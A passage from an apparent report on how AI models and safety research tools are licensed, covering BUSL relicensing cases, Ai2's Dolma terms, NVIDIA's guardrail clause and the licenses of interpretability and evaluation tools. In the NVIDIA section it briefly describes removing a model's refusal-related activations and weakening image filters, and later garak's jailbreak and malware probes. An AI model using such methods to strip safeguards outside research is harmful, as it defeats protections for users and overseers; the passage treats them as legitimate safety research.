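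The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and mailing lists, and nobody from the leading law firms they contacted completed the survey. The respondents' experience was also with open source licenses. They recommended familiar texts for those, since a company's lawyers have to review a license again after even a small change. A generator that lets each owner choose from fifteen optional clauses creates this same work, although its standard wording should make the review quicker.

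### Tracking what people do

These studies measured labels, files and code. They did not observe whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose or decided against it because of a license. Even if a hundred companies had dropped plans for a surveillance product because of a license, or had secretly violated its terms, this data would not show it.

McDuff and colleagues accept that owners can now count how many people adopt behavioral-use licenses but have almost no way to check whether users obey them. They warn that people may become cynical about the licenses if this continues, and that violations may increase. The researchers suggest several tools that could help:

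- A public place to report suspected violations, similar to the forums where people discuss open source licenses.
- Model fingerprints, which are hidden patterns of behavior that let an owner recognize a model after someone has renamed or adapted it.
- Watermarks in a model's output, so that an owner can trace a piece of text or an image back to the model.

Fingerprints could help an owner find a copy whose license is missing. Cursor's users found such a copy when they spotted Kimi's name in Cursor's network traffic. Watermarks could link a harmful image to the model that made it. In both cases, the owner would still need to find the person responsible.

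These methods suit AI safety tools less well than chatbots and image generators. A safety classifier may return only the word "safe" or "unsafe", which is too little text to carry a watermark. An interpretability library has no weights to fingerprint. An owner could make the software report how it is used, but users could remove that feature as easily as a license-key check, and honest researchers might refuse to use a tool that sent details of their experiments to someone else.

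## What happened when owners changed a license

When an owner changes a project's license, researchers can compare the project before and after to look for changes in people's behavior. Counts of license labels can't show whether a restriction had an effect, because projects with different licenses also differ in many other ways. The before-and-after comparison is still imperfect, since owners tend to change a license when something else is happening, such as a new competitor or pressure from investors.

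### Terraform and OpenTofu

HashiCorp made the best-known move to BUSL. Its product Terraform lets engineers describe servers and networks in text files, then sets them up automatically. On August 10, 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform from the Mozilla Public License, an open source license with mild copyleft terms, to BUSL. The company wanted to make it harder for others who did much less of the development to compete with it.

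More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its license change. Fifteen days after the change, a group of Terraform users announced that they would continue the open source version separately as OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Programmers call this a hard fork.

Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, measured who did the programming in the year before and the year after the license change. She collected the commits (saved sets of changes) from both years and identified the regular contributors' employers using GitHub profiles, email addresses and manual searches.

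Regular contributors employed by HashiCorp wrote 93% of the lines added to Terraform in the year before the change and 90% in the year after. Only two outsiders contributed regularly in either year, so Foster concluded that Terraform had almost no outside community to lose. Her figures suggest a small loss among occasional contributors, however. People with fewer than five commits made about 200 commits in the first year and 140 in the second, although Terraform's total commits rose by half. Foster didn't look up everyone in that group, so some may have been HashiCorp employees.

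OpenTofu attracted 31 regular contributors from 11 organizations in its first year. None of them had contributed to Terraform before. Together they made 540 commits, a third as many as HashiCorp's regular contributors made to Terraform over roughly the same period. More than half of the new lines came from employees of one company, Spacelift, which sells a service for managing Terraform and similar tools.

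The fork survived largely because companies with a commercial interest in Terraform paid people to work on it. If the owner of a popular evaluation harness moved it to BUSL, AI companies that depend on it could also fund a fork. A probe library that two graduate students maintain would probably not find companies to fund one.

OpenTofu's founders could start from the last open source version of Terraform because HashiCorp's license change applied only to later versions. Anyone with an old copy of an attack-testing tool could likewise keep using it under the old license, even if new versions had a stricter one.

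### Redis and Elastic

Foster made the same comparison for two projects whose owners chose source-available licenses other than BUSL. Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch, and Redis makes a database of the same name that keeps its data in memory for speed. Both companies objected to cloud providers earning money from their software without contributing enough in return. Redis told ITPro that it had no other way to compete with Amazon and Google (*Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete”*).

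| Project and date of change | Owner's share of commits before | Owner's share after | Regular outside contributors before | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, February 2021 | 92% | 91% | 3 | 2 |
| Terraform, August 2023 | 82% | 91% | 2 | 2 |
| Redis, March 2024 | 28% | 74% | 12 | 0 |

The owner's share includes only employees who contributed regularly, which Foster defined as making at least ten commits to Elasticsearch or five to one of the other projects. Each period is a year long, except for the six months after the Redis change.

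Redis lost all twelve of its regular outside contributors, who worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Ericsson and had made 54% of its commits. Redis's own regular contributors partly made up for the loss, going from an average of 82 commits per half-year to 154. Total commits still fell by about 30%, from roughly 295 per half-year to 208.

Eight days after Redis changed its license, former contributors started a fork called Valkey under the Linux Foundation. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from 10 companies, including 18 who had worked on Redis. Redis had promised in a 2018 blog post that the database would always stay under its permissive BSD license. Contributors can't rely on such a promise the way users of a BUSL version can rely on its change date.

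Amazon forked Elasticsearch on its own and named the fork OpenSearch. In the first year, Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the added lines. Their share fell to 63% in the year before Amazon transferred the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

Both owners later offered an open source license again, alongside their source-available ones. Elastic did so in August 2024 with the Affero GPL, and Redis did so in May 2025. Redis's chief executive admitted that the restrictive terms had damaged the company's relationship with its community, according to *Open source relicensing business risk*.

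Foster chose these three projects because their license changes led to lasting forks, which is unusual. She counted about 18 projects that companies had moved away from open source since 2018, but found only five lasting forks, all from changes by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. Her study measured commits, not users, so it can't show how many people stopped using the software or how many kept using it and ignored the new terms.

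The Redis result is the most worrying for safety research software, because interpretability libraries and evaluation tools often depend on contributors from rival laboratories and universities. A project that one company writes almost alone risks losing much less programming work if it restricts its license.

### CockroachDB and the question of revenue

Cockroach Labs moved its database, CockroachDB, from Apache 2.0 to BUSL in 2019, with a three-year delay before each version became open source. In August 2024 it announced that new versions would come under its own, stricter enterprise license, which sets no date for them to become open source. Under that license, companies with annual revenue under $10 million can use the database for free, but larger ones have to pay.

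Versions Cockroach Labs had already published under BUSL keep their change dates, but users who want later features or fixes have to accept the new terms. A research group that adopts a BUSL evaluation tool faces the same risk.

Days after the announcement, *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), by the analyst firm RedMonk, examined whether such changes help the companies that make them. It covered four public companies: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. For each, RedMonk charted revenue, market value and net income over time and marked the date of the license change. It couldn't include Cockroach Labs, which is private and doesn't publish its accounts.

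Revenue kept growing at about the same rate after the license changes. Market value rose greatly at MongoDB and moderately at Elastic, but fell at HashiCorp. None of the four companies was profitable. RedMonk found no clear link between leaving open source and a company's value.

The evidence is limited, especially for BUSL, which only HashiCorp had adopted. RedMonk had about a year of HashiCorp's results after the change. IBM agreed to buy the company in April 2024, so for part of that year its share price probably reflected the terms of the sale more than the license. Confluent had changed its license two and a half years before going public, so RedMonk had no figures from before the change to compare.

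RedMonk also acknowledged that nobody knows how the companies would have done without the changes. The changes could have helped even if growth stayed steady, because a cloud provider might otherwise have taken many of the companies' customers. RedMonk disclosed that Elastic, HashiCorp and MongoDB were its clients. A company that sells an evaluation tool shouldn't count on BUSL to raise its revenue, but these charts don't show that the license is useless.

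### Ai2 and the Dolma dataset

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, changed its terms in the opposite direction. In 2023 it introduced the ImpACT licenses, named after its values of impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. They cover datasets and models, while Ai2 releases code under a permissive license such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Ai2 assigns each dataset or model a risk level, and that level determines what others may do with it:

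| Action | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it and build on it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share the original | Yes | No | No |
| Share something built from it | Yes | Yes | No |

Use restrictions apply at every level, and anyone who shares the material must pass them on in an enforceable agreement. Before publishing something built from the material, developers must also fill in a short impact report on how they made the new work and what they intend it for, and then post the report publicly. If someone breaks a use restriction and doesn't resolve the matter within 30 days, Ai2 can respond without going to court by announcing the violation on its website.

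The high-risk terms could suit a test set of dangerous prompts, because researchers could use the prompts in their own laboratories but couldn't repost them. The owner would still have to choose carefully who gets the first copies.

Ai2 used the medium-risk license for Dolma, a huge text dataset it released in August 2023 for training its language model OLMo. The license defined derivatives very broadly, to include any model trained on some of the data and any application that contained such a model.

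A researcher might use passages from Dolma to train a small classifier that estimates whether a closed language model was trained on a given text. To publish the classifier, the researcher would have to pass on Ai2's use restrictions and file an impact report. A company that built the classifier into an auditing product would have the same duties.

On April 15, 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, an open data license that mainly requires users to credit the source. Ai2 explained in *Making a switch* (2024) that researchers had used Dolma in ways it hadn't expected. Some tried to work out what data closed models were trained on, while others trained multilingual models or tested more efficient training methods. Their feedback persuaded Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible license.

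Existing users didn't have to download Dolma again to get the new terms, and they could change the license on anything they had built from it. Ai2 had originally planned to use the ImpACT licenses with the OLMo project, but it had already released OLMo itself under Apache 2.0 that February.

Ai2 designed the restrictions itself, so its decision to drop them is fairly good evidence that they got in researchers' way. Some of the work they hindered was a form of auditing, which is useful for safety. But Ai2 gave no figures for how many projects the license had delayed or how use of Dolma changed afterward, and it didn't report whether the restrictions had prevented any misuse. It acknowledged that its attempts to remove personal information and hateful content from the data were imperfect, and called for continued work on possible harms.

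### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, also publishes its own models. Since early 2025, some of its licenses have contained a clause that directly affects research on safeguards.

The first NVIDIA Open Model License, dated June 14 (NVIDIA, 2024), had no such clause. It was looser than the company's license from the previous year, which barred people from using the models to improve other language models. The 2024 license forbade illegal uses such as unlawful surveillance and harassment, and otherwise mostly encouraged users to behave responsibly.

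By January 6, 2025, NVIDIA had tightened the license. Under the new version, a user's rights ended automatically if they bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail or other technical limitation in the model. The text appears on the page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail*, a set of safety filters for Cosmos, its family of video-generating models. NVIDIA (2025) kept the clause unchanged in a version dated April 28.

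NVIDIA (2025) softened the clause on October 24 so that users lost their rights only if they weakened a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case." A company could now replace NVIDIA's filter with its own, which it might need to do if the original blocked too many harmless requests.

### What the clause meant for researchers

Researchers who study safeguards often have to break them. In one common experiment, a researcher finds the pattern in a model's activations that accompanies a refusal, removes it while the model runs, and checks whether the model answers harmful requests. If it does, the researcher has learned something about how refusal works and how easily an attacker could remove it. But under the January 2025 terms, the researcher might have lost the right to use the model, even if nobody else saw its answers.

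The license didn't specify whether a model's trained tendency to refuse counted as a guardrail "contained in" the model. The phrase "technical limitation" is broad enough to include it. On that reading, a tester could try a hundred attack prompts and would lose the license only if one worked.

The clause was even more awkward for the Cosmos filters, because they were themselves guardrails. One of them blurs any face larger than 20 by 20 pixels. A researcher who raised that limit to 40 pixels to see how many faces got through would have made the filter less effective, which would have terminated their license. NVIDIA's page warned that the filters could misjudge prompts and label offensive content as safe, so outsiders had good reason to test them.

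The October 2025 exception helped companies more than researchers, because someone studying a model without its safeguards doesn't want a similar safeguard in its place. Researchers could put a filter between the model and everyone outside the laboratory, and study the unfiltered answers themselves. They could also run the model on an isolated computer and argue that isolation is a guardrail appropriate for an experiment, but it would be harder to argue that isolation is "substantially similar" to a model's training to refuse.

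NVIDIA removed the clause from many of its models, although an explicit exception for security and safety research would have solved most of this problem.

### From the Nemotron license to OpenMDW

NVIDIA's Nemotron family consists mainly of language models and includes a safety classifier. The Nemotron Open Model License, dated December 15 (NVIDIA, 2025), has neither a guardrail clause nor an ethics policy. It resembles Apache 2.0. Its copyright grant is irrevocable, although users lose their rights if they sue someone over alleged copyright or patent infringement by the model.

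NVIDIA switched its models to the new license at different times. Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that the company released Nemotron 3 Nano under the older Open Model License, the October 2025 version, on the same date that appears on the new license. The larger Nemotron 3 Super also launched under the older license in March 2026, and VentureBeat warned companies about that license's guardrail clause. NVIDIA later changed the license on the model's download pages. In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, a user called __JockY__ welcomed the end of what they called "rug-pull clauses."

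Then, on April 2, NVIDIA released a general Open Model Agreement with nearly identical terms (NVIDIA, 2026). The following month it announced a move to OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation license that can cover a model's weights, code, documentation and data together. NVIDIA would use it for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron and Cosmos (Linux Foundation, 2026). It released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning under the license on August 11 (NVIDIA, 2026).

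| Date of text | License | If a user weakens a guardrail | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | NVIDIA Open Model License | No special term | Models released under this version |
| January 2025 | Same license, revised | Rights end | Cosmos 1.0 and its safety filters |
| October 2025 | Same license, revised | Rights end unless the user has a suitable substitute | Nemotron 3 Super at launch |
| December 2025 | Nemotron Open Model License | No special term | Nemotron 3 Super after the change, Nemotron 3 Content Safety |
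| April 2026 | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | No special term | None named in NVIDIA's August 2026 list of model families |
| May 2026 | OpenMDW 1.1 | No special term | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Cosmos 3, Alpamayo, Ising |

In August 2026, NVIDIA's open source page still listed the older license, alongside Apache 2.0, for the company's robotics, biology and weather models. NVIDIA had said that four model families, including its robotics family, Isaac GR00T, would move to OpenMDW in future releases.

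It can be hard to tell which terms apply even to a single model. The August list puts the Nemotron 3 family under OpenMDW 1.1. NVIDIA's (2026) download page for one version of Nemotron 3 Super names the Nemotron license, while its page for a ready-to-run package, *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B*, names the older Open Model License. A researcher who plans to remove the model's safeguards should therefore save the license text that came with their copy.

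For the safety classifier, Nemotron 3 Content Safety, the catalogue entry for the Nemotron license also links to Google's terms for Gemma, presumably because NVIDIA built the classifier from a Gemma model. If so, anyone who uses the classifier may still have to follow Google's list of prohibited uses, even though NVIDIA has dropped its own.

OpenMDW could simplify licensing for new safety tools. The owner of a sparse autoencoder could release its weights, training code and saved activations under one set of terms. But like any license, it covers only what the owner has the right to license, so it wouldn't remove conditions that came with the original language model.

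### DeepSeek, Gemma and moves toward restriction

Other developers dropped behavioral terms. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under its own license, which prohibited military use, among other uses. A month later it released R1 under the MIT license, and in March 2025 it used the same license for an updated V3. Google released its first three generations of Gemma models under terms with a separate policy on prohibited uses, then released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026.

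Google's license change matters more for new interpretability work than for existing tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders work with earlier Gemma models, which were released under the restrictive terms. A researcher can't avoid those terms by running the same autoencoders on Gemma 4, because its activations are different.

Some developers instead chose stricter licenses for later models. xAI put tighter terms on Grok 2 than on Grok-1, and Meta set commercial limits on Muse Spark Open two months after releasing the smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Meta also withholds the weights of its strongest models, which gives it much more control than any license clause could.

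### Competition for users or a judgment about safety

A company can drop a behavioral restriction because it drives users away, even if it also prevents some harm, so the changes at Ai2, DeepSeek, Google and NVIDIA don't show that such restrictions are ineffective. When rival models are available under MIT or Apache 2.0, every extra clause gives a customer's lawyers another reason to choose a rival.

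NVIDIA has an especially strong reason to attract users, since people who build on its models may also buy its chips. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron* says Nemotron's main competition is Chinese open models. It adds that companies might adopt AI more slowly if the only American alternatives were expensive closed models, which would hurt NVIDIA's sales.

The official reasons for adopting OpenMDW were also about convenience. NVIDIA's Kari Briski described it as a simpler, more consistent standard. Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation pointed out in *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models* that the MIT and Apache licenses weren't designed for AI models. Neither argued that the guardrail clause had failed or that removing safeguards had become less dangerous.

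NVIDIA still seems to care about the safeguards. On the page for the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, it advises users not to bypass a guardrail unless they replace it with a substantially similar one. The wording is almost the same as in the October 2025 clause, but users who ignore the advice keep their license.

NVIDIA changed the license on Nemotron 3 Super without replacing the model, which gives researchers an unusual chance to measure the clause's effect. They could count how many people uploaded versions without the safeguards before and after the change. They would need to allow for the burst of interest that follows any release, perhaps by comparing Nemotron 3 Super with a similar model whose license stayed the same. The count would also miss anyone who removed the safeguards privately, including most of the people the clause was presumably meant to stop.

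## Which licenses interpretability and evaluation tools carry

NVIDIA's guardrail clause applied to models and filters, but the software researchers use to inspect and test models rarely has such terms. Most well-known tools are under MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow every use that a behavioral-use license would forbid.

### Ten research tools

The table covers a hand-picked sample of ten AI safety research tools. Seven are interpretability projects, several of which build on one another, and three are evaluation tools from a government institute, a nonprofit and a chip company.

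| Tool | Owner or maintainer | Purpose | License and date of record | Other terms a user may meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | TransformerLensOrg | Reading and changing activations | MIT, May 2024 | License of the model under study |
| nnsight | NDIF team | The same, including on models too large for the user's computer | MIT, October 2024 | Remote runs need an access key |
| SAELens | Decode Research | Training and analyzing sparse autoencoders | MIT, version 6 | Licenses of the autoencoders it loads |
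| Neuronpedia | Decode Research | Exploring a model's features on a website | MIT, April 2026 | Licenses of the models behind its data |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic Fellows program | Tracing which features lead to an answer | "Open source", 2025 | License of the model under study |
| tuned-lens | AlignmentResearch | Following a prediction as it forms, layer by layer | MIT, September 2025 | License of the model under study |
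| dictionary_learning | Marks, Karvonen and Mueller | Training sparse autoencoders | MIT, undated copy | License of the model under study |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Running and scoring evaluations | MIT, September 2026 | Licenses of the test sets |
| Petri | Meridian Labs | Holding automated conversations that look for misaligned behavior | MIT, 2026 | Terms of the tested model |
| garak | NVIDIA | Probing models for security weaknesses | Apache 2.0, December 2024 | Terms of the tested model |

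The license information for four of these tools comes from Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of code repositories, in its entries for *transformerlens*, *nnsight*, *neuronpedia* and *tuned-lens*. For three others, it comes from the projects' own pages: Decode Research's *SAELens*, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. For Petri, it comes from SourceForge's mirror of the code, *Inspect Petri*, and for Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's *dictionary_learning*, from another developer's copy. Some of these records are more than two years old, so anyone who plans to rely on a license should read the license file in the current release.

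Eight of the ten tools are under MIT and one is under Apache 2.0. For the tenth, circuit-tracer, the table relies on Anthropic's description of it as open source. None of the ten has a delayed-open or behavioral-use license. The sample doesn't show that every major tool is open, because it leaves out several important evaluation tools, including EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM, Microsoft's PyRIT and software from the evaluation group METR.

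The tools depend on one another. The dictionary_learning code uses nnsight to read activations. SAELens can load Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders. Anthropic worked with Decode Research to connect circuit-tracer to Neuronpedia, and the graphs for Gemma models use transcoders from the Gemma Scope project. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what one part of the model computes instead of reconstructing the model's activations.

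If the owner of nnsight released new versions under BUSL, the maintainers of dictionary_learning would have to stay on the last MIT version, find a replacement, or tell their own users about the restriction. Because the field shares so much code, restricting one library would affect people who had never heard of it.

A restrictive license might still do little to keep a technique from spreading. Neuronpedia reports that several groups wrote their own versions of the method behind circuit-tracer, which traces how a model's features influence one another as it produces an answer. Copyright wouldn't have prevented this, because it doesn't cover methods.

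### Why the owners chose open licenses

*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) gives the fullest explanation for opening a tool's code. Neuronpedia had been running since 2023, and each research collaboration added functions to it. A small team of engineers had to build these functions and spend time checking with the researchers that each one was right. Once the code was open, researchers could write the parts they understood best and leave the interface to Neuronpedia's developers.

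The team stopped most major changes for two months to clean up and document the code for release. Lin invited people to run private copies with their own models and data, and to build start-ups on the code. Decode's diagram of this plan shows researchers, start-ups and laboratories copying Neuronpedia and sending improvements back. The MIT license doesn't require them to send anything back, so the plan relies on their finding it worthwhile.

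Lin says the team built a prototype for attack-testing by making a few changes to the part of Neuronpedia that strengthens or weakens a model's features. The team could easily have extended the prototype to topics such as deception and violence. Lin presents this as one of the possibilities that open code creates, but an owner worried about misuse might have wanted to control it. The MIT license also lets strangers build such a tool.

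Of the ten tools, garak has the most obvious potential for misuse. It sends prompts to a model, including known jailbreaks and requests for malware, and uses detectors to flag answers that count as failures. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) designed it both for people who attack systems by hand and for staff who want to run automatic checks because, they write, many security teams have little experience with AI. NVIDIA's *garak* says the tool was made open source to "lift the LLM security poverty line", presumably so that organizations with small budgets can test their models too.

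A behavioral-use license would fit garak badly, because one of its prompt sets is designed to make a model write code for malware. Read literally, a ban on generating malware would forbid this test whenever the model wrote the code. The license would need an exception for security testing, which a criminal could also claim.

Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025. In May 2026 it handed full control of the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, because it wanted people across the industry to see Petri's results as neutral. The open license already let rivals inspect and run the tests, but they might still have distrusted a test if a competitor controlled its future versions. Changing the owner addressed that worry, which no license could have done.

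None of these explanations mentions a funder's requirement. Lin thanks the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's former Superalignment team for their contributions to Neuronpedia, but gives only practical reasons for the release. A grant agreement can require open publication without the recipient mentioning it, so determining how much influence funders had would require reading the agreements.

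### Evaluation platforms that companies sell

Delayed-open licenses came from companies with a product to protect, so commercial evaluation platforms are a likely place to find them. These platforms record what an AI application does, score its answers and help developers compare versions. Their customers mostly want their own applications to work, but the same functions are useful for safety testing.

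| Platform | License of the main code | What the owner reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | MIT | Some security and administration features |
| Agenta | MIT | Access roles, single sign-on and audit logs |
| LangWatch | Apache 2.0 | Alerts, most data sources and longer storage |
| Arize Phoenix | Elastic License 2.0 | Selling the software as a managed service |

Langfuse, Agenta and LangWatch are open core, meaning the main program is open source but some extra features need a paid license. Two of them have recently expanded the open part. In June 2025, Klingen, Rawert and Deichmann announced in *Doubling Down on Open Source* that all of Langfuse's remaining product features would move to the MIT license, including the use of one language model to grade another's answers. They said that AI was changing quickly, and that open features would let users improve their applications faster and tell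 the company what direction to take next.

Five months later, Agenta's *Launch Week #2 Day 4* (2025) announced the same step for the company's evaluation features, which it called the core of the product. Agenta also moved its everyday development to the public repository, which until then had only mirrored finished releases.

These companies charge for features that large organizations need to manage their staff and meet security rules. Researchers can run the evaluations without those features. The owner can therefore earn money without delaying the open release of the research code, which makes this arrangement a direct alternative to BUSL for funding an evaluation tool. It would be less useful to the maintainer of a small interpretability library, because few of the library's users would need features such as audit logs.

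An open-core repository contains code under two licenses, and someone copying code carelessly could confuse them. To prevent this, LangWatch's *Open-core licensing* describes keeping all the restricted code in one folder and naming each file's license on its first line, in a standard form that software can read. The owner of a safety tool could keep restricted attack prompts separate from open code in the same way, although anyone could still read the prompts if the repository were public.

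Phoenix is the clear exception among the four. Arize AI's *arize-phoenix 22.0.1* (2026) lists the version of November 21, 2026 under the Elastic License 2.0 and, in the next line, calls Phoenix "fully open source". The Open Source Initiative would disagree, since it objected when Elastic, which wrote the license, described its own products that way. But people can run Phoenix on their own computers for free, with all its features.

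The Elastic License allows modification and redistribution. Its three main limits are that users may not offer the software to others as a managed service, get around license keys, or remove legal notices. Elastic says it tried to keep only the limits that protect its products and brand from abuse. A laboratory could therefore test its models for free with Phoenix, which uses this license. An auditor who gave each client a login to a hosted copy would risk breaching the license, because that closely resembles a managed service, even if the auditor charged only for advice.

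Large companies can find even these terms inconvenient. SK Telecom, the Korean operator, permits internal use of software under the Elastic License 2.0, but its *Elastic License 2.0 Guide* tells employees to consult the company's open source office before they put such software in a product. Langfuse is stricter about code it depends on, and says it runs an automated check on every change to its main server to keep out components with non-permissive licenses. If a popular evaluation library switched to BUSL or a RAIL, a check like this would probably reject it before anyone had considered whether the restriction mattered.

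Arize also holds patents on parts of Phoenix. A patent can cover a method, so it might stop a competitor who wrote a similar program without copying any code. For an owner who fears that a coding agent will rewrite the tool, a patent would offer more protection than any of the licenses. However, a patent is slow and expensive to get, and it would also affect researchers who came up with the same method independently.

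The Elastic License has no change date, so its restrictions on a version never expire. Dynatrace, a larger software company, agreed to buy Arize in August 2026, according to Arize's competitor Langfuse (2026). The buyer could put future versions of Phoenix under whatever terms it likes. Versions that people already have would remain under the Elastic License and would become open source only if the owner relicensed them.

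### What a delay would have meant

The table uses the release histories of Phoenix and Inspect to show which version of each tool would be open source by now if its owner had used a delayed-open license from the start, with a separate change date for each release.

| Tool | Newest version listed | Newest open version on December 5, 2026, with a two-year delay | With a four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
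| Phoenix | 22.0.1 | 6.1.0 | Much older, if any |
| Inspect | 0.3.271 | 0.3.49 | None before April 2028 |

Phoenix 6.1.0 came out on December 3, 2024, and is sixteen major versions behind the current release. Inspect was first released in April 2024, so a four-year delay wouldn't have made any of it open source yet. The UK AI Security Institute has instead published it under the MIT license since at least May 2024, the release date in its citation file, *Inspect AI* (2024).

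Version numbers somewhat exaggerate the difference, since Phoenix published three releases on some days and many probably changed little. An old version would also keep working for old experiments. But Inspect's newer releases come with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and a user restricted to the December 2024 code would have to pay for two years of additions and fixes or go without them.

### How rare the exceptions are

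None of the fourteen research tools and commercial platforms is under BUSL, the Functional Source License, a RAIL or research-only terms. One is under the Elastic License, and three reserve some features for paying customers.

Fourteen well-known tools can't show how common the exceptions are across the field. Choosing well-known tools may have excluded exceptions, because a restrictive license can keep a tool from becoming well known. People have used McDuff and colleagues' generator to make behavioral-use licenses for source code, so some small safety projects may well have such terms. Searching a full package catalogue for each license by name would give a better estimate.

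The count does support the narrower conclusion that researchers can do a lot of interpretability and evaluation work today without accepting any restriction on how they use the code. The owner of a new tool who adds a use restriction will therefore be asking users to accept a term that many of the alternatives don't have.

### Classifiers and sparse autoencoders

Trained artifacts are more likely to have restrictions because their makers often start with someone else's model. A company usually builds a safety classifier by training an existing language model further on labeled examples. The classifier contains the original weights with some changes, so the original license still applies.

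Meta's Llama Guard 3 is under the Llama 3.1 license, whose use policy bans using the model to run critical infrastructure, with no obvious exception for safeguards. If an electric company helped run a power grid with a model whose license has no such ban, Meta's policy, on a plain reading, would still forbid using Llama Guard 3 to screen that model's answers, even though the filter would make the grid safer. The company could use another classifier or ask Meta for permission.

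Google built its ShieldGemma classifiers, introduced in 2024, from Gemma 2 models and released them with its list of prohibited uses. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, from its gpt-oss models and kept their Apache 2.0 license. All of these classifiers do a similar job, so their terms differ more because of their base models than because of how dangerous a filter is.

Sparse autoencoders can have looser license terms than their base models. Google DeepMind published the Gemma Scope autoencoders under a Creative Commons license that mainly requires credit. A researcher who loads one with SAELens uses code under the MIT license, autoencoder weights under Creative Commons and a Gemma 2 model under Google's terms.

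The interpretability company Goodfire released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two of Meta's models in January 2025. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) called them open source in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. That can be accurate for the autoencoders, but users also have to run the Llama models, which remain under Meta's terms.

Published data from these tools raises the same problem. When Neuronpedia opened, it released more than four terabytes of data covering eleven models, including over 50 million written explanations of features and three billion activations. Decode describes the code and data as MIT-licensed. It can license whatever it owns in the collection under MIT, but it can't remove a condition that a model's developer has placed on the use of that model's outputs. Someone who only wants to look up a feature can ignore this, but anyone who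 plans to train a commercial model on the explanations should first find out which model generated them.

### A classifier with two sets of terms

The license record for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Content-Safety also links to Google's terms for Gemma, which suggests that NVIDIA trained the classifier from an older Gemma model. If it did, restrictions could accumulate for a start-up that wants to train the classifier further on fraudulent messages and sell the result to a bank.

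1. Under the Nemotron license, the start-up must give the bank a copy of the license and keep NVIDIA's copyright and patent notices. If NVIDIA's release includes a notice file, the start-up must also include a sentence that credits NVIDIA as the licensor. It may put its own changes under different terms.
2. The modified classifier still contains weights that come from Gemma. The start-up must therefore pass on Google's prohibited uses to the bank.
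3. The start-up can add restrictions of its own, such as a ban on resale. It can't remove the ones from Google.

The bank has to follow all three sets of terms. They don't contradict each other, because the Nemotron license allows people who change the model to add conditions. But ScanCode's catalogue lists the license as "Permissive", which fairly describes NVIDIA's text but not all the terms the bank must follow. A compliance program that checked only this label would approve the classifier without detecting Google's policy.

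The bank doesn't have to put NVIDIA's license on its own chatbot's code. NVIDIA's definition of derivative works excludes anything that stays separable from the model or merely connects to it, which covers a chatbot that sends each message to the classifier and waits for the result. The bank must still keep its use of the classifier within Google's policy.

Even without Google's terms, the Nemotron license requires more of users than Apache 2.0 does, because they must indemnify NVIDIA. This means covering its costs if a third party brings a claim over their use or distribution of the model. Apache 2.0 requires this only of people who choose to offer a warranty or accept similar obligations when they redistribute the software. US federal agencies generally can't agree to unlimited future costs, because Congress has to approve their spending, and some public universities have similar rules.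 Their lawyers might reject the classifier over the indemnity clause even if they accept its use restrictions.

NVIDIA's license also requires users to agree to obey export and sanctions laws. The Open Source Initiative rejects such a condition, so the license probably isn't open source, even though it doesn't restrict any particular use.

If NVIDIA trained a new version from Gemma 4, which is under Apache 2.0, Google's policy would no longer apply. Choosing a base model without use restrictions is therefore the easiest way for the owner of a safety classifier to keep its license terms simple.

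### Who may use the tools, and who does

MIT and Apache 2.0 grant the same rights to every user. The other licenses treat users differently depending on what they do or who they are.

| User | MIT and Apache tools | Phoenix | Llama Guard 3 | Nemotron-3-Content-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Any use | Research and teaching | Within Meta's policy | Within Google's policy, if it can accept the indemnity |
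| Nonprofit evaluator | Any use | Its own tests, but not a hosted service for others | Within Meta's policy | Within Google's policy |
| Start-up | Any use, including sale | Inside its own product, but not as a hosted copy | Within Meta's policy | Within Google's policy, which it must pass on |
| Large AI company | Any use | Internal tests | Separate license needed above Meta's user threshold | Within Google's policy |
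| Government body | Any use | Internal tests | Not for military work without Meta's permission | Within Google's policy, and the indemnity may rule it out |

The table covers only what the licenses permit. There is evidence, mostly from the makers, that some of the permissively licensed tools are in use. Anthropic says it has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri was also used in a collaboration with OpenAI.

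*Garak*, the announcement of a demonstration at the security conference DEF CON, lists NVIDIA, Microsoft and AI security start-ups among garak's users. NVIDIA says that many companies have built successful products on the tool. A delayed-open license would have made those companies pay for this kind of commercial use, and they might have chosen another tool or written their own instead.

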